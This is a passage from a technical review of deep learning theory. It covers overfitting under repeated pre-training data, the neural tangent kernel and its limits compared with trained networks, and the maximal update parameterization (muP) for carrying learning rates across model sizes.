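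Their estimate of this information was not a rigorous measure of description length. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provided one. A student model generates candidate pieces of text, and a teacher model selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone who has the student's starting point and a record of the selections can repeat the training exactly, so the record is a complete description of the trained student. The record is short when the student and teacher make similar predictions. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it came to about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Using 1 bit per parameter instead of 16 in the simple bound above would reduce the result from 0.5 to about 0.13.

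### The return of repeated data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computation spent on pre-training grows about fourfold. Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

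Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computation. With standard settings, overfitting returned. Too many passes over the text raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

Regularization then worked again. The best weight decay for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual value. With the learning rate and number of passes tuned as well, the loss fell steadily with model size, following

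loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Theories of simple regression models had already predicted that the rise in double descent disappears when regularization is well tuned. This prediction came from models far simpler than a transformer, and it held for transformers in a regime that developers had hardly used when theorists made it.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Kim and colleagues projected a loss of 3.27 for an average over an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of methods.

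Small batches have also become useful again. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), smaller batches raised the best number of passes over the data from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 112 for one with 153 million. Further changes to the recipe raised these numbers to 32 and 240. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that, on a much smaller collection of 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, the loss was lowest after about five passes and then rose steeply. The safe number of repetitions seems to depend on the size of the model, the amount of text and the training recipe.

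The scaling law from the one-pass period did not survive the change so well. The Chinchilla law has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Because the terms for model size and data are separate, having less text should cost a small model and a large one the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it costs large models more when training repeats the text. They proposed a law that links the two quantities and fits much better. They also hid random words in the model's input as an extra form of regularization, which was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text.

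The Chinchilla law is therefore a clearer example of what the objection describes than the 2016 bounds. It worked well for the systems of its time but stopped fitting when developers changed the training regime. However, it was a curve fitted to experiments rather than a theory derived from how networks learn.

The description-length bound also applies to repeated data. It correctly predicts that repetition eventually causes overfitting, but it is too pessimistic about when. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, and their bound was lowest after about one pass. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that the actual loss on new text kept falling for 9 to 14 passes in experiments on 10 to 100 million tokens.

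Yang and colleagues also developed a theory that covers both regimes. When computation is small relative to the data, their equations behave almost as if every example were new. With more computation, errors tied to the particular examples build up from one pass to the next. In the case they analyzed most closely, where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, the part of the error that grows late in training differs randomly between models. Averaging E models divides this part by E, which explains why averaging helps and why each model can train for longer. In their experiments with language models, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, using the same computation.

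The theory achieves this by simplifying the network to a fixed set of random features. In this model, training changes only how much weight each feature receives, whereas a real transformer also learns the features.

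## The neural tangent kernel

A kernel method predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. To label a new photograph, it combines the labels of the training photographs and gives more weight to the similar ones. Mathematicians understand such methods much better than they understand neural networks. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that a neural network becomes a kernel method as its layers grow infinitely wide. Theorists could then hope to use existing mathematics to explain deep learning.

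The result extends to many architectures, so new designs did little to undermine it. But it assumes that each parameter hardly moves during training. Within a year, experiments showed that the kernels were less accurate than the convolutional networks they were meant to describe.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

Suppose training moves a network's parameters a short way from their starting values θ₀. The output for an input x is then approximately

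f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The right-hand side is the linearized network, which is linear in the parameters but can still depend on x in a complicated way.

Let the training examples be x_i with targets y_i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One small step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i)

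To find the effect on the output for any input x, take the dot product of this change with ∇f(x):

Δf(x) = −η Σ_i K(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the same parameter changes move the outputs for x and x′ in the same direction, so correcting an error on one input also changes the output for the other.

The equation for Δf(x) holds for a network of any width, as long as the steps are small. In most networks, however, K changes as the parameters move, and nobody can solve the equation in advance. Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the layer before. They proved that as the layers grow wider, K approaches a formula that depends only on the depth, the neurons' fixed function and the spread of the starting weights. K then keeps that value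 throughout training. If the network's output starts at zero, its final prediction is

f(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i)

where the numbers c_i are the ones that make the predictions match every training target.

For example, suppose two training examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and both targets are 1. Then c₁ and c₂ are both 2/3, because 2/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. For a new input with kernel values of 0.9 and 0.6 with the two examples, the prediction is 2/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 1.

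The kernel also determines how fast the network learns. In this example, errors that are the same on both examples shrink at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Opposite errors, which occur if the targets are 1 and −1, shrink at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a third as fast. With more examples, every pattern of errors is a mixture of basic patterns (the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix), each of which shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that the slow patterns tend to be the noisier ones, which gives a reason for the common practice of stopping training early.

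### Why the kernel stays fixed

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why width matters:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j·x)

Here w_j holds the input weights of neuron j, φ is its fixed function and a_j is its output weight. Let n be 10,000, so that the factor in front is 0.01, and let the weights and the neurons' outputs have a typical size of 1. At the start the 10,000 terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is around 100 and the network's output is around 1.

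Training can change this output by about 1 without moving any weight far. If every a_j moves by 0.01 in the helpful direction, each neuron adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output. These additions all have the same sign, so together they come to 1.

The linear approximation omits the effect of changing a_j and the neuron's own output at the same time. If the input weights also shift enough to change each neuron's output by 0.01, the omitted part is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 per neuron, or at most 0.01 across all 10,000 neurons, so the approximation is accurate to within about 1 percent. The kernel is an average over these neurons, and it hardly changes because each neuron has changed by only about 1 percent. With 100 neurons, the weights would have to move by 0.1, and the omitted part could reach 0.1.

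Lee, Xiao and colleagues checked this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the example, and the kernel changed even less. In the original experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel of a network of width 10,000 stayed almost fixed over 200 steps, while at width 500 it grew noticeably.

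If no neuron changes much, the inner layers still represent the input almost as they did at random initialization. A very wide network of this kind can fit its training data, but it does not learn features.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this behavior comes from the scale of a model's output, not its width. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far to reach the same targets, so the linear approximation becomes accurate. They called this lazy training, and it can happen in almost any model. Simon and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments, in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and lined up with the directions that the three neurons used. With a multiplier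 of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. A narrow network can therefore be lazy, and an infinitely wide one can learn features if engineers scale its weights differently, as in the maximal update parameterization (muP).

### What the kernel made provable

For very wide networks, the kernel provided the guarantee of convergence that neural networks had lacked during the years of neglect LeCun described. Training drives the loss to zero if every pattern of errors shrinks at some positive rate. Jacot and colleagues proved that this happens when all the inputs have the same length and the network has at least one hidden layer with a suitable neuron function. Other groups showed that the weights of networks with large but finite width stay close to their starting values, and used this to prove that these networks reach zero training error.

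Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) then proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a wide enough finite network, when fully trained, makes nearly the same prediction as its kernel on a new input. The width their proof requires grows with the number of training examples. Networks used in practice usually have far fewer units per layer than training examples, so the theorem does not cover them.

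The kernel also led to new generalization bounds. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes one by Cao and Gu, which for a network with L layers and N training examples is proportional to

L √(yᵀK⁻¹y / N)

where y is the list of training labels and K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples. In the example with two training points, yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.33 when the labels agree and 4 when they are opposite. The bound is lower when similar examples have similar labels, so unlike uniform stability it depends on the labels.

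Theorists welcomed the kernel mainly because it replaced a hard optimization problem with a convex one. A neural network's loss is a complicated function of its parameters, and gradient descent might get stuck far from the best solution. This cannot happen in a convex problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits the theory with reviving the study of kernel regression. A review, *Deep learning* (2021), judged that the most complete generalization results for models with more parameters than examples had come from this linear setting.

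Some of these results are precise enough to predict how well a linearized network will do on new examples, given the statistics of the data. Simon and colleagues also credit linearized models with reproducing double descent and scaling laws. Because each architecture has its own kernel, theorists can calculate from a linearized network's architecture which functions it will learn most easily (its inductive bias).

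### Kernels against the networks they approximate

Lee and colleagues reported excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearized versions, even for a wide residual network. Others later compared the two on harder tests.

Arora and colleagues devised a way to calculate the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Earlier researchers had thought this infeasible for a data set as large as CIFAR-10 when the network included pooling, a step that averages each feature over the whole image. Researchers could instead approximate the kernel from a network of ordinary size, but this could lower accuracy by 5 percentage points even on the easy task of telling airplanes from cars.

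They compared each kernel with a matching network that had 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalization (a way of rescaling values inside the network). The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Layers | Network, with pooling | Kernel, with pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling |
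|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.81% | 70.47% | 59.97% | 64.47% |
| 4 | 80.93% | 75.93% | 60.20% | 65.52% |
| 6 | 83.75% | 76.73% | 64.11% | 66.03% |
| 11 | 82.92% | 77.43% | 69.48% | 65.90% |
| 21 | 83.30% | 77.08% | 75.57% | 64.09% |

The best kernel reached 77.43 percent accuracy, about 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel. The matching network was 5.5 points more accurate. Without pooling, extra layers raised the network's accuracy from 60 to 76 percent but barely improved the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on the kernel probably could not fully explain why neural networks succeed. The networks in this test were less accurate than the regularized Inception network in the random-label experiment.

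Chizat and colleagues made standard convolutional networks lazier. The networks performed worse, until they were no better than some classical linear methods.

Kernels did better than networks when data were scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared the two on random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, a 14-layer kernel was right 36.57 percent of the time and a 34-layer residual network 33.15 percent. With 640 images the kernel's lead shrank to about one percentage point, and with 1,280 the network could be more accurate.

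This suggests comparing how fast the two improve as data are added, which Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) did in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images, and trained its kernels with the same optimizer and settings. In each case the test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images:

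| Model | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 39% |
| Kernel of the actual network at its start | 0.185 | 35% |

A difference in exponents matters more than a gap of a few points because its effect grows with the amount of data. By these figures, a thousandfold increase in data would nearly double the ratio of the infinite kernel's error to the network's.

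Vyas and colleagues also varied the width. Networks a quarter as wide and networks 16 times as wide both had exponents of about 0.28, still well above the kernel's. When they kept the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network, its accuracy first improved and then declined toward the kernel's. The infinite-width limit is thus accurate for networks so wide that they perform worse than ordinary ones.

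Vyas and colleagues tracked the network and the kernel during training to find out when they began to differ. The two behaved alike for about 140 batches, or half of the first pass through the data. The network's own kernel then began to change, and it kept improving for most of training. When the researchers took the kernel from the finished network and fitted it to the same training images, it did about as well as the network. Changes in the kernel therefore accounted for the network's advantage, which a theory with a fixed kernel does not explain.

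The kernel can also overestimate how well a real network will do. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels. They calculated the basic patterns (eigenfunctions) of a network's starting kernel and labeled each image by whether a chosen pattern was positive or negative for that image. Linearized networks did much better than the real ones on these tasks.

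During training, a real network's kernel shifted toward the labels. This made the network fit the training data much faster, but on these tasks it also overfitted. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues confirmed this by using a trained residual network's kernel in a linear model. That model learned the training labels faster than one using the network's kernel from before training, but it did much worse on new images. On the ordinary task of separating five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the same kind of shift greatly improved some networks' accuracy.

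Even so, the kernel ranked the tasks correctly. Labels based on patterns with smaller eigenvalues were harder for both linearized and real networks, and the real networks took more steps to fit them. The same was true of a second set of tasks, on which the real networks were more accurate than the linearized ones. Researchers can often use the kernel to predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but its estimate of the accuracy may be far too high or too low.

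### Whether missing feature learning explains the gap

Most theorists attribute the kernel's weaker performance to the lack of feature learning. Sernau (2024) disagrees in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, arguing that an infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every feature that training could have produced. The final layer can give useful features more weight and the rest less, so the features themselves don't need to change. Sernau proves that any change to the distribution of features is equivalent to some change in the final layer's weights.

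Sernau instead blames the optimizer, at least in part. The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, whereas engineers mostly use Adam. Sernau derived a kernel for a slightly modified Adam and tested it in a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. Each version of the model had a different feed-forward step:

- an ordinary one, with all its weights trained
- one whose first weight matrix stayed frozen at its random start
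- one replaced by a standard kernel
- one replaced by the new kernel

The standard kernel had a higher loss than the frozen version. Neither could learn features in this step, so feature learning can't explain the difference. The new kernel closely matched the frozen version over a wide range of widths.

This shows that the optimizer matters, but it does not show that feature learning is unimportant. Sernau predicts that the new kernel would match the fully trained model at infinite width, but leaves testing this to future work. The theorem is about what an infinite layer can represent, not how many examples it needs to find a good solution. The optimizer also cannot explain the gap that Vyas and colleagues measured, because they used the same optimizer for the networks and the kernels. The networks still improved faster than the kernels with more data when the researchers removed momentum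 (a running average of past gradients) or replaced random batches with the full data set.

### The kernel and the transformer

Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel a year after the transformer, but before transformers had displaced convolutional networks in image recognition. Nearly all the tests above used convolutional networks, and the kernel performed worse than they did while they were still the standard design. Its theorems remained true, but they described lazy networks, which engineers had little reason to build. Changes in design did not cause the kernel's decline, so that decline is poor evidence for the objection.

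The later move to transformers raised the separate question of whether the kernel could cover attention at all. Hron, Bahri and colleagues explain in *Infinite attention* (2020) why the usual proofs fail. In most layers, each output is a sum over many neurons, and randomness averages out as the layer widens. But attention calculates one score for each pair of positions. A ten-token sentence has 100 scores however wide the network is, so their randomness never averages out.

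Greg Yang had proposed a solution in 2019 that changes how attention scales its scores. Each score is computed from the dot product of a query and a key, each with d entries. If d is 10,000 and the entries are random numbers of size 1, the dot product is around 100. Transformers divide it by √d, which gives a score of about 1. Yang divided by d, which gives about 0.01. The scores then approach zero as d grows, and the proof works. But Yang had noted that if all the scores are zero, every position gets equal weight and attention only averages the whole text. Making the starting query and key weights identical avoids this problem, but Hron and colleagues showed that attention with Yang's scaling still cannot reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer.

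Their own solution keeps the division by √d and lets the number of attention heads grow without bound, so the randomness averages out across heads. In this limit, attention can reproduce the convolutional kernel. However, their formulas for this scaling use the raw scores instead of the exponential weighting that real transformers apply.

The extension gave theorists a kernel for networks with attention, along with software that could apply it to texts of different lengths. Hron and colleagues demonstrated the software on movie reviews. On CIFAR-10, their attention kernels moderately improved on the best earlier result for comparable fixed kernels.

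The attention kernel did not provide a theory of how language models learn. Like the other kernels, it stays fixed during training, so it leaves out the changes that made real networks better than their kernels. The amount of computation is also a problem, because exact kernel regression needs a value for every pair of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion pairs. If each of the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 counted as an example, there would be about 9 × 10²² pairs.

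The growth of training data probably reduced the kernel's usefulness more than the new architecture did. The kernel had been most competitive with neural networks when trained on a few hundred images, and in experiments by Vyas and colleagues its disadvantage grew with the amount of data. Mathematicians could derive a new kernel for attention, but it would still be fixed and so could not learn features.

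### Present uses

Arthur Jacot also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, which calls linearized networks unrealistic in several critical ways. For example, they often greatly overestimate how many examples a network needs. The paper still recommends them as a solvable case for building intuition, as physicists use the hydrogen atom. It compares lazy training to a material that bends under a small force without its atoms rearranging. The linear theory of bending is still useful to engineers when the force is small.

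The changes may be small enough in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models remain nearly linear during fine-tuning. The kernel here comes from the pre-trained weights, not random ones, so it already reflects the features the model learned in pre-training.

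Earlier experiments on images help explain why this could work. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training aligns the kernel with the task. They expected a linear approximation around the trained weights to be good for similar new tasks, because the parameters would not have to move far. By the same reasoning, the approximation should be less reliable when developers train the model for a very different task.

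If fine-tuning is nearly linear, the kernel can also be used to trace a model's outputs to its training data, because the kernel's prediction is a sum with one term for each training example. In the earlier calculation with two examples, the first contributed 0.6 and the second 0.4. A developer could use the same arithmetic to estimate which fine-tuning examples led to an unwanted answer. This would not work as well for pre-training from a random start, because the kernel changes too much for a single set of similarities to describe the whole process.

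Theorists have also begun to apply the kernel to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The original theory assumed fixed training data and targets. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, a network predicts future reward and corrects each prediction using its own next prediction, so the targets move as the network learns. The data also change, because the system encounters different situations as its behavior changes.

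*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the kernel equations to changing batches and moving targets, and solves them for networks with very many parameters. It also uses the theory to design an exploration method, which let a system learn from fewer attempts in a simple grid world. That test is much simpler than training a language model, but the extension removes two assumptions, fixed batches and fixed targets, that had kept the kernel from being used in reinforcement learning.

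The kernel has so far had only a minor part in theories of how language models learn from rewards. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about training that rewards answers a program can check. Its proofs apply the kernel to a small, fully connected network that helps select which of the language model's attempts to learn from, but not to the language model itself. The small network receives only ten numbers about each attempt, and its designers can make it as wide as the theorems require.

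## Feature-learning limits and the transfer of learning rates across model sizes

Features stay fixed in the kernel limit because of how theorists scaled the output layer. A different scaling gives an infinite-width limit in which the network learns features. This limit led to a practical method for choosing learning rates, and theorists have since extended it to many components that engineers introduced.

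### An infinite-width limit in which features change

In the earlier example with 10,000 hidden neurons, the output was the sum over the neurons multiplied by 1/√n, or 0.01. In 2018 several groups studied networks that take the average instead, so the multiplier is 1/n, or 0.0001. Moving each output weight by 0.01 now changes the output by only 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move by about 1, which is as much as its initial size. If the learning rate is large enough to move the weights this far, every neuron changes substantially, however wide the network is.

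Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treated neurons as particles in a gas, with each neuron's weights giving the position of one particle. With enough particles, only their density needs to be tracked. They proved that stochastic gradient descent changes this density according to an equation that does not depend on the number of neurons. They tested this on an 800-neuron network that learned to separate two clouds of points with the same center but different spreads, and the weights closely followed the equation. The proof assumes that training uses each example only once, which later became normal in language-model pre-training.

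These results covered a single hidden layer. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered deeper networks and a family of scaling rules that set the starting weights, the layer multipliers and the learning rate as powers of the width n. Some rules make the network's values grow without bound, and others leave its output unchanged by training. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining rule leads to exactly one of two limits. Either the features change by an amount that does not shrink with width, or the network follows the kernel equation with a fixed kernel.

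The choice matters most for pre-training. In the kernel limit, a pre-trained network is no better a starting point for a new task than a random one. Yang and Hu showed this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word. In the feature-learning limit, the names of American cities and states formed separate groups, but in the kernel limit the vectors remained essentially random. As ordinary networks grew wider, their accuracy rose toward that of the feature-learning limit but did not reach it.

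Yang and Hu called their preferred rule the maximal update parameterization, or muP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable.

### The muP rules

Engineers commonly use a default called the standard parameterization, with one learning rate for the whole network. The best rate changes with the network's width, including when the optimizer is Adam.

Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient, so each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs. If the inputs have a size of about 1 and the weight changes all push the sum in the same direction, one step changes the sum by about nη. With a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.004, that is about 1. With a width of 4,096 and the same rate it is about 16, which would swamp whatever the neuron had been computing. For hidden layers, muP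 therefore reduces the learning rate in proportion to width:

η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀/n

where n₀ is the width at which the engineer tuned the rate. A rate of 0.004 tuned at width 256 becomes 0.004 × 256/4,096 = 0.00025 at width 4,096, and one step again changes the sum by about 1.

The input layer needs no such reduction, because the number of inputs to each of its neurons does not grow with the width. The table shows what happens to each layer when the width grows 16-fold.

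| Layer | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 | Same | Divided by 16 |
| Output | Divided by 16 | Divided by 256 | Same | Divided by 16 |

In a transformer, muP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, as Greg Yang had done for the kernel. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d.

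Using a single learning rate for all layers requires a compromise. If the rate is low enough for wide hidden layers, the input layer, which holds the token vectors, barely learns.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

If muP keeps the best learning rate the same across model sizes, apart from a known factor, a developer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). In a small image network, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192 with the standard parameterization but stayed the same with muP.

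They then trained a transformer with 40 million parameters to translate German into English. With the compute needed to try five random settings on the full model, they could try 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Copying settings from the small model to the full one with muP gave a slightly better typical result, 35.33 against 35.00 on a standard translation score. When they copied settings without muP, training failed.

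The largest model tested was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned a model of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, and copied its settings to the large model. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large model. With the copied settings, the large model's loss on new text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained it with OpenAI's original settings. On a range of tests, it was comparable to the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters.

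This last comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the models. The retrained model mistakenly used a different way of representing positions, and the muP model had to use higher numerical precision because its training kept breaking down. The translation experiment is cleaner because both methods tuned the same model with the same budget.

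The method's theory covers only width. The researchers found that settings also carried over reasonably well to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, but had no derivation for this. They excluded weight decay and other regularization because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model.

Simon and colleagues compare such rules to the Reynolds number, which early wing designers did not account for when they trusted tests on small models.

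### New rules for depth, experts and optimizers

Depth needed its own derivation. The sum that a residual network builds up can grow as engineers add layers, so theorists shrink each layer's contribution:

x(l+1) = x(l) + L^(−α) f_l(x(l))

where L is the number of layers and α is between 0.5 and 1. Going from 2 layers to 128 multiplies each contribution by 1/8 if α is 0.5 and by 1/64 if α is 1. In 2023 Greg Yang and colleagues recommended 0.5 and argued that no value would make settings transfer fully across depth.

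In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 layers to 128 with α = 1, but not with α = 0.5 or plain muP. Their analysis suggests preferring α = 1 because, with smaller values, individual layers become lazy as the network gets deeper, even if the network as a whole learns features. They also had to derive new rules for normalization layers, biases, weight decay and a small constant in Adam that prevents division by zero. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, the new rules saved about 12 percent of the computation compared with muP when both used their best shape, and 34 percent in a model with 179 layers.

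Many developers make a transformer's width about 100 times its depth, following 2020 experiments that used the standard parameterization. Dey and colleagues argue that those experiments put deep models at a disadvantage by using settings that were wrong for their depth. With the new rules, models only about 10 times as wide as they were deep did nearly as well.

In a mixture of experts, engineers need a rule for setting the learning rate of the router, the component that chooses which experts process a token. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the router keeps the base learning rate while the experts' rate falls in proportion to width. With this rule, the best rate carried over between widths, but it still fell when training lasted longer, so developers who tune on short runs must correct separately for training length. The number of experts, their size and the share used for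 each token can also grow independently, and each may need its own rule.

The Muon optimizer required another derivation because it updates a weight matrix as a unit. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives a general condition for scaling width and depth together and tests it with Muon and a related optimizer, Shampoo. With Shampoo, rules like those of Dey and colleagues kept the best learning rate stable across both width and depth. With Muon, neither the standard parameterization nor a depth rule like the one recommended in 2023 kept it stable across depths.

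*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) combines Muon with compressed attention, as Kimi K3 does. The best learning rate was the same for models from 240 million to 8 billion parameters, but each model trained on only 1.3 billion tokens. For the largest model, that is about 0.16 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that developers often aim for. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) studies recent models that combine attention and recurrent layers.

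The rules do not always produce a better model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared muP with an ordinary default on models of 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied across these sizes by a factor of 2 with muP and 5 with the default, but the default had the lower loss at every size.

### Doubts about why muP works

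The calculation for hidden layers assumed that all the weight changes push a neuron's sum in the same direction. If their directions were random, most would cancel and the sum would change by about √n η instead of nη. The learning rate would then need to fall only with the square root of width, from 0.004 to 0.001 in the example. Theorists use the term "alignment" for the degree to which the weight changes line up with the inputs.

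In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured alignment while training transformers. It was usually between the two extremes and changed considerably during training. They then trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using four parameterizations and three optimizers. When each layer had its own learning-rate rule, learning rates transferred in all four parameterizations, including the one theorists use for the kernel.

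The best combination for Adam was the standard parameterization with a learning rate that stays constant as width grows for the input layer and falls with width for all other layers. This combination uses muP's learning-rate rules but omits its smaller starting weights in the output layer, which were the original route to the feature-learning limit. Yang and Hu had proved that features cannot change in the limit without these smaller weights, but the proof depends on a strong alignment between the starting output weights and the changes in the features. Everett and colleagues treat this alignment as an assumption that may not hold in practice.

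Much of muP's benefit may come from the input layer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that muP gives this layer a much higher learning rate than the standard parameterization does, and that a low rate there can hold back training of the whole network.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious criticism in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, finding that μP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. The assumptions fit cases where an example's output changes mainly because of its own gradient, but in a large batch the gradients of all the other examples interfere. If the examples are unrelated, this interference is about √(B/n) times as large as the example's own effect, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the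 network's width. With about a million tokens and a width of 2,048, that factor is about 23. In the theory, n grows without bound while B stays fixed, so the interference disappears.

The measurements suggest that, after this early stage, wide and narrow layers should change by the same fraction of their size at each step. With Adam and weight decay, the weights settle at a size where growth and shrinkage balance, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay. If a model is made 16 times as wide, for example, muP might lower η from 0.004 to 0.00025. With λ still at 0.1, the fraction would fall to a quarter of its previous value. Raising λ to 1.6 would keep ηλ, and therefore the fraction, the same.

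In the experiments, which included models with a billion parameters, learning rates transferred well only when λ rose in this way. For most of training, then, weight decay was canceling muP's reduction in the size of the updates, leaving only a gentler start. Engineers already use a gentle start called warmup, in which the learning rate begins low and rises. Kosson and colleagues got most of muP's benefit without muP by using a stronger, exponential warmup, although training was less stable at high learning rates. Ordinary linear warmup worked less well, even when it took up half of training.

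Physicists repaired Carnot's proof after his theory of heat failed, but nobody has yet given a comparable proof for muP in a realistic network. This gap matters in practice because a developer who followed the original rules and left weight decay at its usual setting would get poor transfer on a long run, and could not have predicted this from the original theory.

### Why a small model is a good guide

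Even if every assumption held, the infinite-width limit would not explain why tuning a small model works. It implies only that the best learning rate and the loss both converge eventually as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* points out that tuning a small model requires the best learning rate to converge at a much smaller width than the loss. The small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate has nearly stopped changing, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large one.

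Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP settles at a value above zero as the network widens. The proof covers networks of any depth trained by gradient descent, but only linear ones, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. With one training example of standard size and L trained layers, the best rate for a single step approaches 1/L, or 0.25 for four layers. As width grows, the best rate shrinks toward zero in the standard parameterization and grows without bound in the parameterization used for the kernel.

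But transfer helps little if the best learning rate settles slowly as models get wider. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) calculates how quickly it must settle for tuning a small model to beat tuning the large one directly. The penalty for a slightly wrong learning rate grows with the square of the error. So if doubling the width halves the remaining gap in loss, it must also shrink the error in the learning rate by a factor of more than √2, about 1.4.

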